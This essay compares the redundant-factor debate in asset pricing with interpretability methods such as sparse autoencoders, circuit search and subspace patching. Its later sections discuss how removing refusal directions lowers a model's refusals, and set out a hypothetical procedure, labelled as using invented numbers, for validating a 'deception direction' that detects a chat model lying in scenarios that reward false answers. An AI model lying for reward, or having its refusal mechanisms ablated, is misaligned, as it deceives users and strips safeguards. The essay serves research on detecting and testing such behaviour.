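Their benchmark was six standard factors: the market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum. They added each of the 153 candidates to these six in turn, and listed all 127 ways to divide the seven factors into those that earn returns of their own and those spanned by the first group. They calculated the probability of each division given the data, and added up the probabilities of those in which the candidate was spanned. They accepted as many candidates as they could while keeping the expected share of mistakes below 20%, then tested the remaining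 candidates in pairs, threes and larger groups.

The procedure classified 126 factors as spanned. With a benchmark that shared only the market factor with the original, it classified 122 as spanned, 116 of which were also on the first list. Together the two lists contain 132 factors, leaving 21 that neither benchmark spanned. These include measures of cash profits, research spending and accruals, and two seasonality factors based on returns more than five years old.

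The study's count of 132 redundant factors is probably too high. Chib and colleagues acknowledge that a 20% error rate is lenient, though they report that the final count changed little at 10%. The 20% limit also applies to each benchmark's list separately, so the combined list could have a higher share of mistakes.

The most important problem is that 87 of the original 126 came from tests of pairs, and the error rate for those tests is the share of pairs that are wrong, not the share of factors. One factor can appear in many pairs. In an extreme case, 78 correct pairs could come from just 13 factors, while 19 wrong pairs could add another 38. The wrong pairs would then make up about 20% of all pairs but contribute about 75% of the factors.

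The name "fake anomalies" for spanned factors is also misleading. All eight momentum factors count as fake because the benchmark already contains momentum, even though their returns may be real.

### Weak correlations and 60 components

Chen and Zimmermann reject the view that the zoo consists mostly of copies. In their data on 207 predictors, the typical correlation between two long-short portfolios is close to zero, and almost all the correlations are below 0.5. They also needed 60 principal components, the combinations of portfolios whose returns vary most, to account for 90% of the total variance.

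This evidence is compatible with 13 themes. Most pairs of factors come from different themes, so a typical correlation is a poor measure of duplication within a theme. In Jensen and colleagues' data, only 9% of pairs share a theme. If every such pair had a correlation of 0.58 and every other pair had zero, the average correlation would be 0.05.

A result of 60 components also doesn't show that there are 60 distinct ideas. In the same simplified model, with all 153 factors equally volatile, explaining 90% of the variance would take 117 components, even though the factors would have only 13 common movements. The other 104 components would account for movements specific to individual factors.

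Spanning tests check whether known factors explain a new factor's average return, while correlations and principal components describe how factors move together. Suppose the known factors explain all of a new factor's average return but only 20% of its monthly variance, and the other 80% comes from swings that average out to zero. The known factors span the new one, but its correlation with them is weak, and a principal component analysis would count most of its movement as new. The zoo can therefore contain many independent movements, only a few of which earn a return.

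The two sides also used different portfolios. Chen and Zimmermann followed the original papers' methods, while Chib and colleagues weighted stocks by market value, which tends to lower average returns and so leaves less for a benchmark to explain.

Economists are closer to agreeing that there are few distinct factors than to agreeing which ones they are. In *Selecting and Testing Asset Pricing Models*, Feng, Lan and colleagues (2026) started with a set of 97 factors and added and removed them one at a time until the chosen factors explained the rest. They ended with the same eight factors from several starting models. Size was one of the eight, but it dropped out of Jensen and colleagues' combination of themes. So did profitability, which was the strongest of the new factors under double selection.

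### How latents split and combine

Interpretability researchers can create duplicates by training a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three latents in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Because of this feature splitting, the number of latents is a poor count of the features in a network.

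In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues asked whether some dictionary size gives canonical units, meaning a set of units that is unique, complete, and made of parts that can't be divided further.

Stitching tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete by inserting latents from a larger SAE into it. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction of the activations, the latent is novel, meaning the smaller SAE had missed something. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent probably repeats information the smaller SAE already had, which the combined SAE now counts twice. In GPT-2, latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with everything in the smaller SAE's dictionary tended to improve reconstruction, and more similar latents tended to worsen it. Larger dictionaries contained both kinds, and the novel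 latents show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

Stitching resembles a spanning test but is cruder, because it leaves the existing latents unchanged when a new one is added, whereas a regression re-estimates the coefficients of the known factors. A latent that mostly repeats old information but adds a little new information could therefore make the reconstruction worse and look redundant.

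Larger dictionaries can combine features as well as divide them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent per object. Because SAE training rewards having few active latents, it favours the larger dictionary. With ten colours and ten shapes, the same training would produce 100 latents from 20 features.

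To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. A latent for Einstein divided into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. This is good evidence against treating "Einstein" as an indivisible unit. It doesn't prove that the network assembles Einstein from those parts, since the second SAE, like the first, is trained to favor sparse descriptions. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and doubt that larger SAEs alone will find canonical units.

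Feature absorption can hide overlap between latents. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". Since the "lion" latent can also carry the first-letter information, training may leave the general latent inactive on "lion". The general latent's label is then wrong for "lion", but its top examples won't show the error. The two latents are also never active together, so their activations look unrelated even though their information overlaps. As with factors, a low correlation doesn't rule out duplication.

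Comparing directions is more reliable, but the number of distinct findings depends on how similar two directions must be to be treated as the same. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore counts groups of mutually similar latents at four cosine similarity cutoffs, from 0.6 to 0.9.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

If SAEs recovered the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize total similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7.

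By this standard, two SAEs for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their latents, and two larger ones for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. SAEs shared fewer latents when their dictionaries were larger and more when they were trained longer. An older SAE design also produced more shared latents, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

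Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but the other SAE had no similar latent. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a latent would appear again.

The missing latents may matter less than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one SAE had a close match in the others. Latents had a match about 75% of the time on average, but most reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones were active less than half as often as the stable ones and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than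 removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different seeds tend to occupy the same region of activation space. An SAE can describe a region in many ways. Take four perpendicular directions, a, b, c and d. Another SAE might instead learn

(a + b + c + d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2

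Suppose two SAEs each learn a set of directions, and every direction in one set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or -0.5 with every direction in the other. At a cutoff of 0.7, no directions would match, even though both sets span the same subspace. The SAEs would differ only in how they divide it.

The evidence for shared regions needs to be compared with chance, though. The unstable latents effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions, and even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a region that large. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier that was trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE and did almost as well in another.

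*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares agreement between SAEs with agreement between random dictionaries. With short training, reconstruction could appear to have plateaued while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training brought the decoder directions closer together, but agreement in the latents' activations and effects lagged behind.

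Even random dictionaries agree somewhat, because each latent has thousands of possible matches. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15, so an average similarity of 0.15 would not be evidence of agreement. But chance can't explain the shared latents in Paulo and Belrose's study, which have similarities above 0.7.

Seeds can also change the results of interventions. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested how well directions from 15 SAEs could reverse an effect inside a model of astronomical images. Changing only the seed moved the success rate by up to 18.4 percentage points. All 15 SAEs beat a random direction, but only two beat the simple method of subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. A researcher who trained only one SAE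 could have reached the wrong conclusion about which method was better.

### One refusal direction or several

The refusal direction began as a single finding. Arditi and colleagues calculated it in 2024 by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, and it controlled refusals in 13 open chat models.

In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimising the effect of the intervention itself. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they reported several directions that control refusal, and also what they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

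a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …

in which r₁, r₂ and so on are fixed directions and none of the weights a₁, a₂ and so on is negative. Every direction in a refusal cone affects refusal. Two teams could therefore report perpendicular refusal directions and both be describing parts of one cone.

Perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms, because removing one at an early layer can change how strongly later layers express the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined independence by the effects of interventions as well as by angles, and found some directions that met this stricter standard. The original direction still works as a way to change the model's behaviour, but that doesn't justify calling it "the" refusal direction.

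### Neurons as units

Some of these problems come from using a dictionary. A network's neurons are fixed once it is trained, so researchers who study them don't have to choose a dictionary size or an SAE seed. But many researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts.

Two reports challenge this view of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still have different jobs in different contexts, so this finding doesn't by itself confirm the 90% estimate.

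If neurons are usually this clear, using them could resolve some of the differences between dictionaries, because every researcher studying a given model would start from the same list. Duplication would remain, since several neurons may do the same job and a feature may depend on many neurons together. Retraining the network from a different starting point would also produce a different set of neurons.

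### A spanning test for directions

Economists ask what a new factor adds once the known factors are included, and researchers can ask the same about a new direction. Stitching measures what a direction adds to reconstruction, but researchers usually care more about predicting a property or changing a behaviour. The test below is meant for those two purposes. It is a proposal, not an established method, and its numbers are invented.

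For prediction, a researcher would fit one probe to the scores on the known directions and another to the same scores plus the new one, then compare them on new text. Suppose a known sentiment direction has a correlation of 0.50 with the labels on film reviews and a new one has a correlation of 0.45. Alone, the new direction explains 20% of the variation in the labels. Its contribution depends on how closely the two sets of scores agree:

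| Correlation between the two directions' scores | Explained by the known direction | Explained by both | Added by the new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25.0% | 25.7% | 0.7 points |
| 0.2 | 25.0% | 37.8% | 12.8 points |

With 4,096 reviews, even the gain of 0.7 points would have a t-statistic of about 6, so the researcher should set a minimum gain in advance, as with single correlations.

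When the known directions are an entire SAE dictionary, double selection could choose which latents to control for. Suppose someone reports a new direction for deception. To test it, a researcher would first keep the latents that best predict deception, then add those whose activations best predict the new direction's scores. A latent for hedging words like "perhaps" might predict deception too weakly to be chosen in the first step. If the new direction mostly detects hedging, the second step would choose that latent, and controlling for it would remove the predictive power that the new direction gets from hedging.

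For interventions, the researcher would remove the known direction, the new direction, and then both. Removing both means removing everything in the plane that contains them, since removing one after the other can leave part of the first behind. Here are three possible outcomes for a model that normally refuses 90% of harmful requests:

| Removed | Mostly duplicates | Separate effects | Hidden backup |
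|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New direction | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Known direction | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 28% | 5% | 5% |

In the column for duplicates, removing the new direction alone lowers refusals by 50 points, but removing it after the known direction lowers them by only 2 more. Removing the backup alone does almost nothing, because the known direction can still produce refusals, but removing it after the known direction lowers them by another 25 points. A researcher who tested each direction separately would keep the duplicate and discard the backup.

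Removing any extra direction may do some damage, so removing the new direction should have a larger added effect than removing a random one. But if removing the known direction had already lowered refusals to 1%, removing even an important new direction could have almost no added effect. In that case, the researcher could weaken the known direction instead of removing it, or measure the model's probability of refusing instead of counting refusals.

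The choice of which direction to keep shouldn't depend on which was found first. In the column for duplicates, the new direction adds 2 points to the known one, while the known direction adds 12 points to the new one. The known direction is therefore the better one to keep, and would be even if it had been found second.

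## When the data cannot choose between explanations

Economists agree that stocks with high book-to-market ratios earned unusually high returns in the decades after 1963, but they still disagree about why. New data, random baselines and corrections for multiple tests can help show that a pattern is real, but they can't show what causes it. Two incompatible explanations may fit the same data equally well.

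### The joint-hypothesis problem

To test whether the market misprices a group of stocks, an economist compares their average return with what investors should earn for the risk. That requires a model of risk, such as the CAPM, and the model may be wrong. The part of the return that the model doesn't explain, α, therefore combines two things:

α = (true reward for risk − reward the model predicts) + mispricing

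Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, because every test of whether prices are right also tests the model used to judge them. As Chen and colleagues note, economists have known since Eugene Fama's 1970 work that a standard test can reject particular theories of risk, but not the general idea that some risk explains the returns.

Either kind of explanation could apply to book-to-market. Companies with high ratios are often in trouble, so their stocks may do worst in a recession, when investors can least afford losses. Investors would then demand a higher return for holding them. Or investors may overreact to bad news and price these companies too low. Adding a value factor to the model, as Fama and French did, brings α closer to zero but doesn't show which explanation is right.

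The answer matters to anyone who holds the stocks, because extra returns that compensate for risk should last longer than those that come from mispricing. A pension fund that thinks it is buying underpriced stocks may also be taking on recession risk.

### Does common movement prove risk?

For a long time, many economists thought that the way stocks move together could settle the question, because common movement looked like a sign of shared risk. In his 2011 presidential address, John Cochrane argued that psychological biases can explain why particular stocks have the wrong price, but not why all the momentum stocks should rise and fall together the next month.

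Kozak, Nagel and Santosh (2018), in *Interpreting Factor Models*, argue that mispriced stocks would move together too. Their argument depends on arbitrageurs, traders who look for mispriced assets and bet against the mispricing. Suppose investors' moods make 500 stocks too cheap and another 500 too expensive, so that buying the cheap ones and shorting the expensive ones earns 0.5% a month. Each stock's return also has a standard deviation of 8% a month. How attractive the trade is depends on whether the stocks move together:

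| | Portfolio's standard deviation | Annual Sharpe ratio | Chance of a losing year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks move independently | 0.5% a month | 3.4 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| The portfolio also has a common movement of 4% a month | 4.0% a month | 0.43 | About 1 in 3 |

If the stocks moved independently, arbitrageurs could profit with almost no risk, and they would keep buying and shorting until the prices were right. If the stocks moved together strongly, arbitrageurs could lose money in many years, so they would trade cautiously and much of the mispricing would survive. Lasting mispricings are therefore tied to common movements. An economist would find the same link between average returns and common movements whether the returns came from rational rewards for risk or entirely from investors' moods.

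The argument assumes only that the market has a few arbitrageurs and that a small number of common movements dominate it. Kozak and colleagues tested one implication by replacing the usual economic factors with the first few principal components of returns, which require no theory. These components explained the average returns of anomaly portfolios about as well as popular factor models did.

A good fit is even less informative if the economist can choose any factor at all. Let μ be the average returns of some portfolios and Σ the table of their covariances. Combine the portfolios with weights w = Σ⁻¹μ. The covariance of each original portfolio with this combination is then

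Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹μ = μ

so a single factor explains every average return perfectly, whatever caused the returns. Kozak and colleagues call the existence of such a model "almost a tautology". What carries information is that a few factors with large common movements can do the job.

Trading can also make stocks move together. In Cho's (2018) model, arbitrageurs' capital rises and falls with some factor, so the stocks they trade become sensitive to that factor even if the underlying businesses have nothing to do with it. Cho found that this effect explained a substantial part of the differences in anomalies' betas.

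More refined tests based on returns have the same limitation. Kelly, Pruitt and Su (2018), in *Characteristics are Covariances*, use a stock's characteristics to estimate its changing exposure to unobserved common factors. Their method assigns any return that those exposures can't explain to a separate "anomaly" term. This is a good way to test whether characteristics stand in for exposure to common movements. But if Kozak and colleagues are right, we should expect a small anomaly term under either explanation.

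Evidence other than the returns themselves may be more useful. In *Mispricing Factors*, Stambaugh and Yuan combined 11 prominent anomalies into two factors and found that measures of investor sentiment predicted the factors' returns, especially on the short side. Mispricing would explain this, because short selling is harder than buying, so overpricing should last longer than underpricing. The evidence isn't conclusive, since sentiment measures may also reflect investors' willingness to bear risk. The weak record of predictors based on risk theories also counts against risk as the usual explanation, though not against every theory of risk.

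### Identifiability in a network

A similar problem arises when several explanations of a network fit the evidence equally well. To define it precisely, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides an interpretability task into three parts:

- The queries are the questions an explanation has to answer about the network, such as what it would output if a researcher set one activation to zero. Some queries matter more than others, so each has a weight.
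- The explanation class is the set of explanations the researcher will consider, such as all linear probes or all circuits.
- The error measure determines how far an explanation's answer is from the network's.

The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = weighted average, over the queries q, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the error measure. The task is identifiable if only one explanation in the class has the lowest error, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as the names of the parts. Existing methods already make all three choices, though often without stating them. When researchers score a probe, for example, the queries are about labels on ordinary inputs, the class is usually the linear classifiers, and the error is the share of wrong labels.

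The same framework separates four ways for an explanation to fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the seed or the number of tests | The best of 32,768 worthless latents seems to detect sentiment |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation in the class fits poorly | A researcher looks for one direction when the network uses a curved shape |
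| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits reproduce the same behaviour |
| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measured something other than what the claim is about | A probe can read sentiment, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it |

More data reduces estimation error but does not by itself reduce the other three. Comparisons with random networks catch many mismatched claims. The sentiment analysis of a random BERT network had both estimation error and a mismatched claim.

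Non-identifiability has two sources, which need different remedies. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is too thin to separate the candidate explanations. It mainly affects methods that predict something from activations. For example, many probes can fit the same labels and then disagree on new text. Narrowing the class of explanations helps, such as by allowing only simple probes. The second source is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, and researchers then have to ask more precise questions, usually through more targeted interventions.

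The dispute over whether risk or mispricing explains returns looks more like underspecification, though economists don't use the term. Both explanations can predict the observed returns, so economists would need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Two components that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of overdetermination, illustrated here with invented film reviews. Let X be 1 if a review contains the word "awful" and 0 otherwise. Two components of the network, A and B, each copy X, and the network flags the review as negative if either A or B is 1.

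Suppose 30% of reviews contain "awful", and a researcher tests each circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. The researcher can also force A or B to 1 in the full network and ask whether the circuit predicts the result, on the understanding that forcing a component outside the circuit leaves its prediction unchanged. The error rates are:

| Circuit | Ordinary reviews | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
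|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| B only | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits perform perfectly on ordinary reviews, and a million more such reviews would not distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse because it rules out the circuit with both components, the only one that predicts every intervention correctly. It also gives no reason to choose A over B, because they are interchangeable.

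As with the backup refusal direction, switching off one component at a time can hide its role. Removing only A or only B leaves the flag unchanged, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters.

In this example, the two interventions that settle the question are obvious. But in a large network, backup components may be active only in some contexts, so nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

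### Counting perfect explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common such ties are in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

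Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for the neurons that carried its intermediate values. To check a match, they used interchange interventions, in which a researcher records an internal value while the network runs on one input and inserts it during a run on another. The network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output would under the same swap. The share of swaps for which this holds is the interchange-intervention accuracy. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

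As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The researchers skipped the densest circuits to save computing time, so the true numbers are higher. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

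These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. The first two differ only in the final step, which receives two values, P and Q, from the last hidden layer. That step is "not P" in one interpretation and "Q and not P" in the other. Their results differ only when P and Q are both 0, which none of the four possible inputs produces. A researcher could force both values to 0 and see what the network does.

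The researchers also tested 56 formulas for XOR on the same network, and only four matched. These four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in that the labels 0 and 1 are swapped for some intermediate values. The pairs themselves differ only by a redundant step. The test therefore ruled out most of the candidate algorithms, but it did not settle where in the network the algorithm was located, because either of two neurons could serve as "A or B", where A and B are the two inputs.

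Ties between explanations may also be less common in networks with less spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, they found fewer explanations as they added gates, up to four. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in language models, which are far too large for an exhaustive search.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

The search that starts from an algorithm comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers the theory as a common language for interpretability, meant to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories unconnected to how a network works.

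In large networks, a variable rarely has its own dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's variables. They swap values in those coordinates and convert the result back into activations. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, the map is linear and amounts to a rotation, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

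*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task if the map between them is unrestricted. The main conditions are that each layer's activations preserve enough information to identify the input, and that for any output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

The reason is that a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activations and calculate any variable of any algorithm itself. After a swap, it can convert the changed coordinates into whatever activations make the network give the required answer. The network never has to compute the algorithm's variables.

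The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that couldn't solve their tasks. For the name-completion task, in which Anna gives Paul the keys, the algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on Pythia language models with random weights. They also reached over 80% with a small random network on a yes-or-no task about whether pairs of inputs were equal.

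If a map can score 100% on a random network, a perfect score on a trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. Similarly, in finance, a researcher can always construct a single factor that explains every average return. In both cases, enough freedom to choose the map or factor guarantees a perfect fit, so the fit is informative only if that choice is restricted.

A harder out-of-sample test exposed the problem. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently fit the particular names rather than a variable for their order. Ordinary held-out sentences had not revealed this because they used the same names as the training sentences.

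Linear maps were more informative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy with a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task, and was close to perfect only at the end. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also be solving part of the task. A researcher who allows only linear maps will also miss anything the network represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They lean toward thinking the features in this task are linear, but say they can't justify this formally.

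### The subspace-patching illusion

Even a linear intervention with a large effect can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined subspace patching, in which a researcher changes one prompt's activations along a single direction v to match another prompt's. If a and b are the activations for the two prompts, the patched activations are

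b + (v·a − v·b) v

If the output changes as though the prompt had changed, it is tempting to conclude that v carries the relevant feature.

A small example with two coordinates shows how this can go wrong. The first coordinate is 1 for prompt a and −1 for prompt b, but the rest of the network ignores it. The second can change the output, but it is 0 for both prompts, so it normally does nothing. Take the direction halfway between them:

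a = (1, 0), b = (−1, 0), v = (1, 1)/√2

Then v·a − v·b = √2, and the patched activations are

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, and the output changes. The patch used a difference that has no effect on the output to activate a pathway that neither prompt had used. Patching either coordinate alone would not have changed the output.

The same problem can arise in language models. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later. Distributed alignment search also looks for directions that change the output when patched. Makelov and colleagues used it on the name-completion task and found a direction that seemed to encode the position of a name, in a layer that earlier work had found contributed almost nothing to the behaviour.

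Makelov and colleagues found a similar illusion for factual knowledge, which may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact by changing weights in layers that didn't seem to store it. But they don't reject subspace patching altogether. In the name task, they found a direction that did represent position, and supported this finding with what was already known about the circuit and with further experiments.

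The example suggests checking v by removing whatever the later layers ignore and patching again. Here only the second coordinate would remain, and patching along it would do nothing because it is 0 for both prompts.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues' summary, they argued, among other things, that an explanation from distributed alignment search is still useful if it lets researchers predict and control the model. This is a fair defence for someone who only wants to change an output, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know where the network normally stores a piece of information.

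### Ways to narrow the choice

Richer interventions are the most direct way to address overdetermination. If some explanation in the class is exactly right, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. In the film-review example, two interventions reduced three candidates to one. Still, when an explanation scores high on one set of interventions, an incompatible explanation could score just as high.

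Another answer is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists often do. This is reasonable for choosing among probes or alignment maps, because a simple one is less able to produce the result by itself. It is less convincing for circuits. Méloux and colleagues ask whether a researcher should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and in their experiments simplicity was not enough to single out one circuit. Preferring simplicity also means making an assumption about the network, and a finding that depends on that assumption is only as reliable as the assumption.

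If a tie remains, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations. With ordinary reviews alone, a researcher would report that either A or B is enough and that the data don't show whether the network uses both. A list of 45,500 interpretations would be too long to be useful, but the researcher could report what they all have in common, such as a neuron that appears in every circuit. In a Bayesian version, the researcher gives each explanation a probability and updates it as results come in. The probabilities would stay spread across tied explanations, and the researcher could choose the next intervention to distinguish between the most probable ones.

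Pragmatists doubt that a single true explanation is necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer can build a bridge without choosing between them. Similarly, a direction that reliably reduces harmful answers may be worth using even if several explanations of it fit the data equally well.

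But usefulness also needs testing against a baseline, and an explanation may be useful for only one purpose. An investor can profit from a factor for years without knowing whether its returns compensate for risk or come from mispricing. The difference starts to matter when other investors discover the factor or a recession arrives. Similarly, a direction that a safety team uses to monitor a model may work well until the model is retrained or used in an unfamiliar situation.

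### What economists cannot do

Economists have fewer ways to choose between explanations, because they can't rerun a market. At best, they can wait for an event that affects only one of the proposed causes. For example, if a new rule made short selling easier for some stocks but not others, overpricing should shrink in the affected stocks, while a reward for risk should change much less. Such events are rare, and other things usually change at the same time.

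Researchers can set any activation in a network to any value, which is a large advantage, but the subspace-patching illusion also depends on this freedom. In the two-coordinate example, patching set the activations to (0, 1), which neither prompt would ever produce. The intervention showed what the network could do in that state, which isn't necessarily what it does when it processes ordinary text. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking whether the activations after an intervention resemble those that real inputs produce.

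## What a credible report of a feature or circuit would contain

Imagine that a researcher reports a "deception direction" in a chat model. When the model gives an answer it knows to be false, its activations supposedly lie further along this direction. The researcher searched 32 layers and five token positions, and calculated a direction in two ways at each, which makes

32 × 5 × 2 = 320 candidates

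This report proposes combining remedies from finance and interpretability into one procedure for testing such a claim, from the first search to publication. Neither field has adopted this procedure, and all the results for this direction are invented.

### Stating the claim

The researcher has to define a lie without referring to the direction. To avoid counting mistakes as lies, they first ask the model each factual question ten times in a setting that gives it no reason to lie, and keep the questions it answers correctly at least nine times. They then put those questions into scenarios that reward a wrong answer, such as a sales pitch, and count a wrong answer as a lie.

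The report names the model checkpoint, the language and the kind of scenario. It also sets minimum effects in advance. Here the direction must beat a text-only classifier by at least 0.03 in AUC, and removing it must lower the rate of lying by at least 10 percentage points.

A claim fails at this stage if no result could count against it. For example, no test could refute "The direction represents deception in some contexts," because the researcher could always attribute a failed test to the context.

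### Choosing one of 320

The researcher needs three sets of responses: 1,000 to calculate the directions, 400 to choose among them and 1,000 to confirm the choice. Half the responses in each set are lies. The first two sets must not overlap because the activations have thousands of dimensions, so a logistic regression can fit the labels of 1,000 responses perfectly even if the labels are random.

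On the 400 responses, a worthless direction has an expected AUC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.03. The best of 320 independent worthless directions would typically reach about 0.58. The best direction actually found, from the last token at layer 18, has an AUC of 0.91.

A log records all 320 scores and anything the researcher tried outside the grid. If the researcher had also run the whole search on two earlier sets of scenarios and then dropped them, the true count would be 960, but the t-statistic required under Bonferroni would rise only from about 3.8 to about 4.05. The log is more useful for checking the pattern of scores than for correcting the count. Neighbouring layers usually carry similar information, so layers 17 and 19 should score nearly as high as layer 18. If they scored 0.55, luck or a bug would be the most likely explanation for layer 18's 0.91.

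The direction scores 0.84 on the confirming set, which other people wrote. If the score had been near 0.5, the claim would have failed, and the researcher could not then have tried the runner-up on the same responses.

The 1,000 confirming responses come from 250 scenarios with four responses each, and responses to the same scenario resemble one another. Treating all 1,000 as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.815 to 0.865, which is too narrow. If the correlation between responses to the same scenario is 0.5, the set contains about as much information as 400 independent responses, and the interval widens to between 0.80 and 0.88. The researcher can account for this by resampling whole scenarios instead of single responses.

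### What the score has to beat

A classifier that uses only the text of the responses scores 0.76, so the direction adds 0.08. The interval for that gain is 0.04 to 0.12, all above the minimum of 0.03. If the text classifier had scored 0.83, the researcher would have had no reason to look inside the model to detect these lies.

An interval of 0.01 to 0.09 would have been inconclusive. The researcher would then need to test a new set of scenarios, with its size fixed beforehand. If the researcher instead kept adding scenarios until the interval cleared the minimum, each addition would be another chance to clear it by luck.

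To find out whether training produced the information, the researcher repeats the search on 99 copies of the network that keep the trained embeddings but have random layers. The researcher chooses among 320 candidates separately for each copy, because using layer 18 every time would put the copies at a disadvantage. The best copy scores 0.74 on the confirming set, lower than the trained network's score, so the p-value is 1/100. If five copies had matched the trained network, the p-value would have been 6/100, and the researcher would have had to drop the claim about training.

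### Repetition and overlap

The researcher repeats the search 20 times, drawing new fitting and choosing sets each time. In 18 of the 20 rounds, the chosen direction comes from layers 17 to 19 and is nearly parallel to the original. If the rounds had produced 20 unrelated directions that all worked, the researcher would have had to drop the claim that there is one deception direction, but not the claim that the model's activations reveal lies.

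A similar search succeeds in four of five other open models. Even if those five were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of models where it would succeed runs from 28% to 99%, so the report should name the models rather than generalise about language models.

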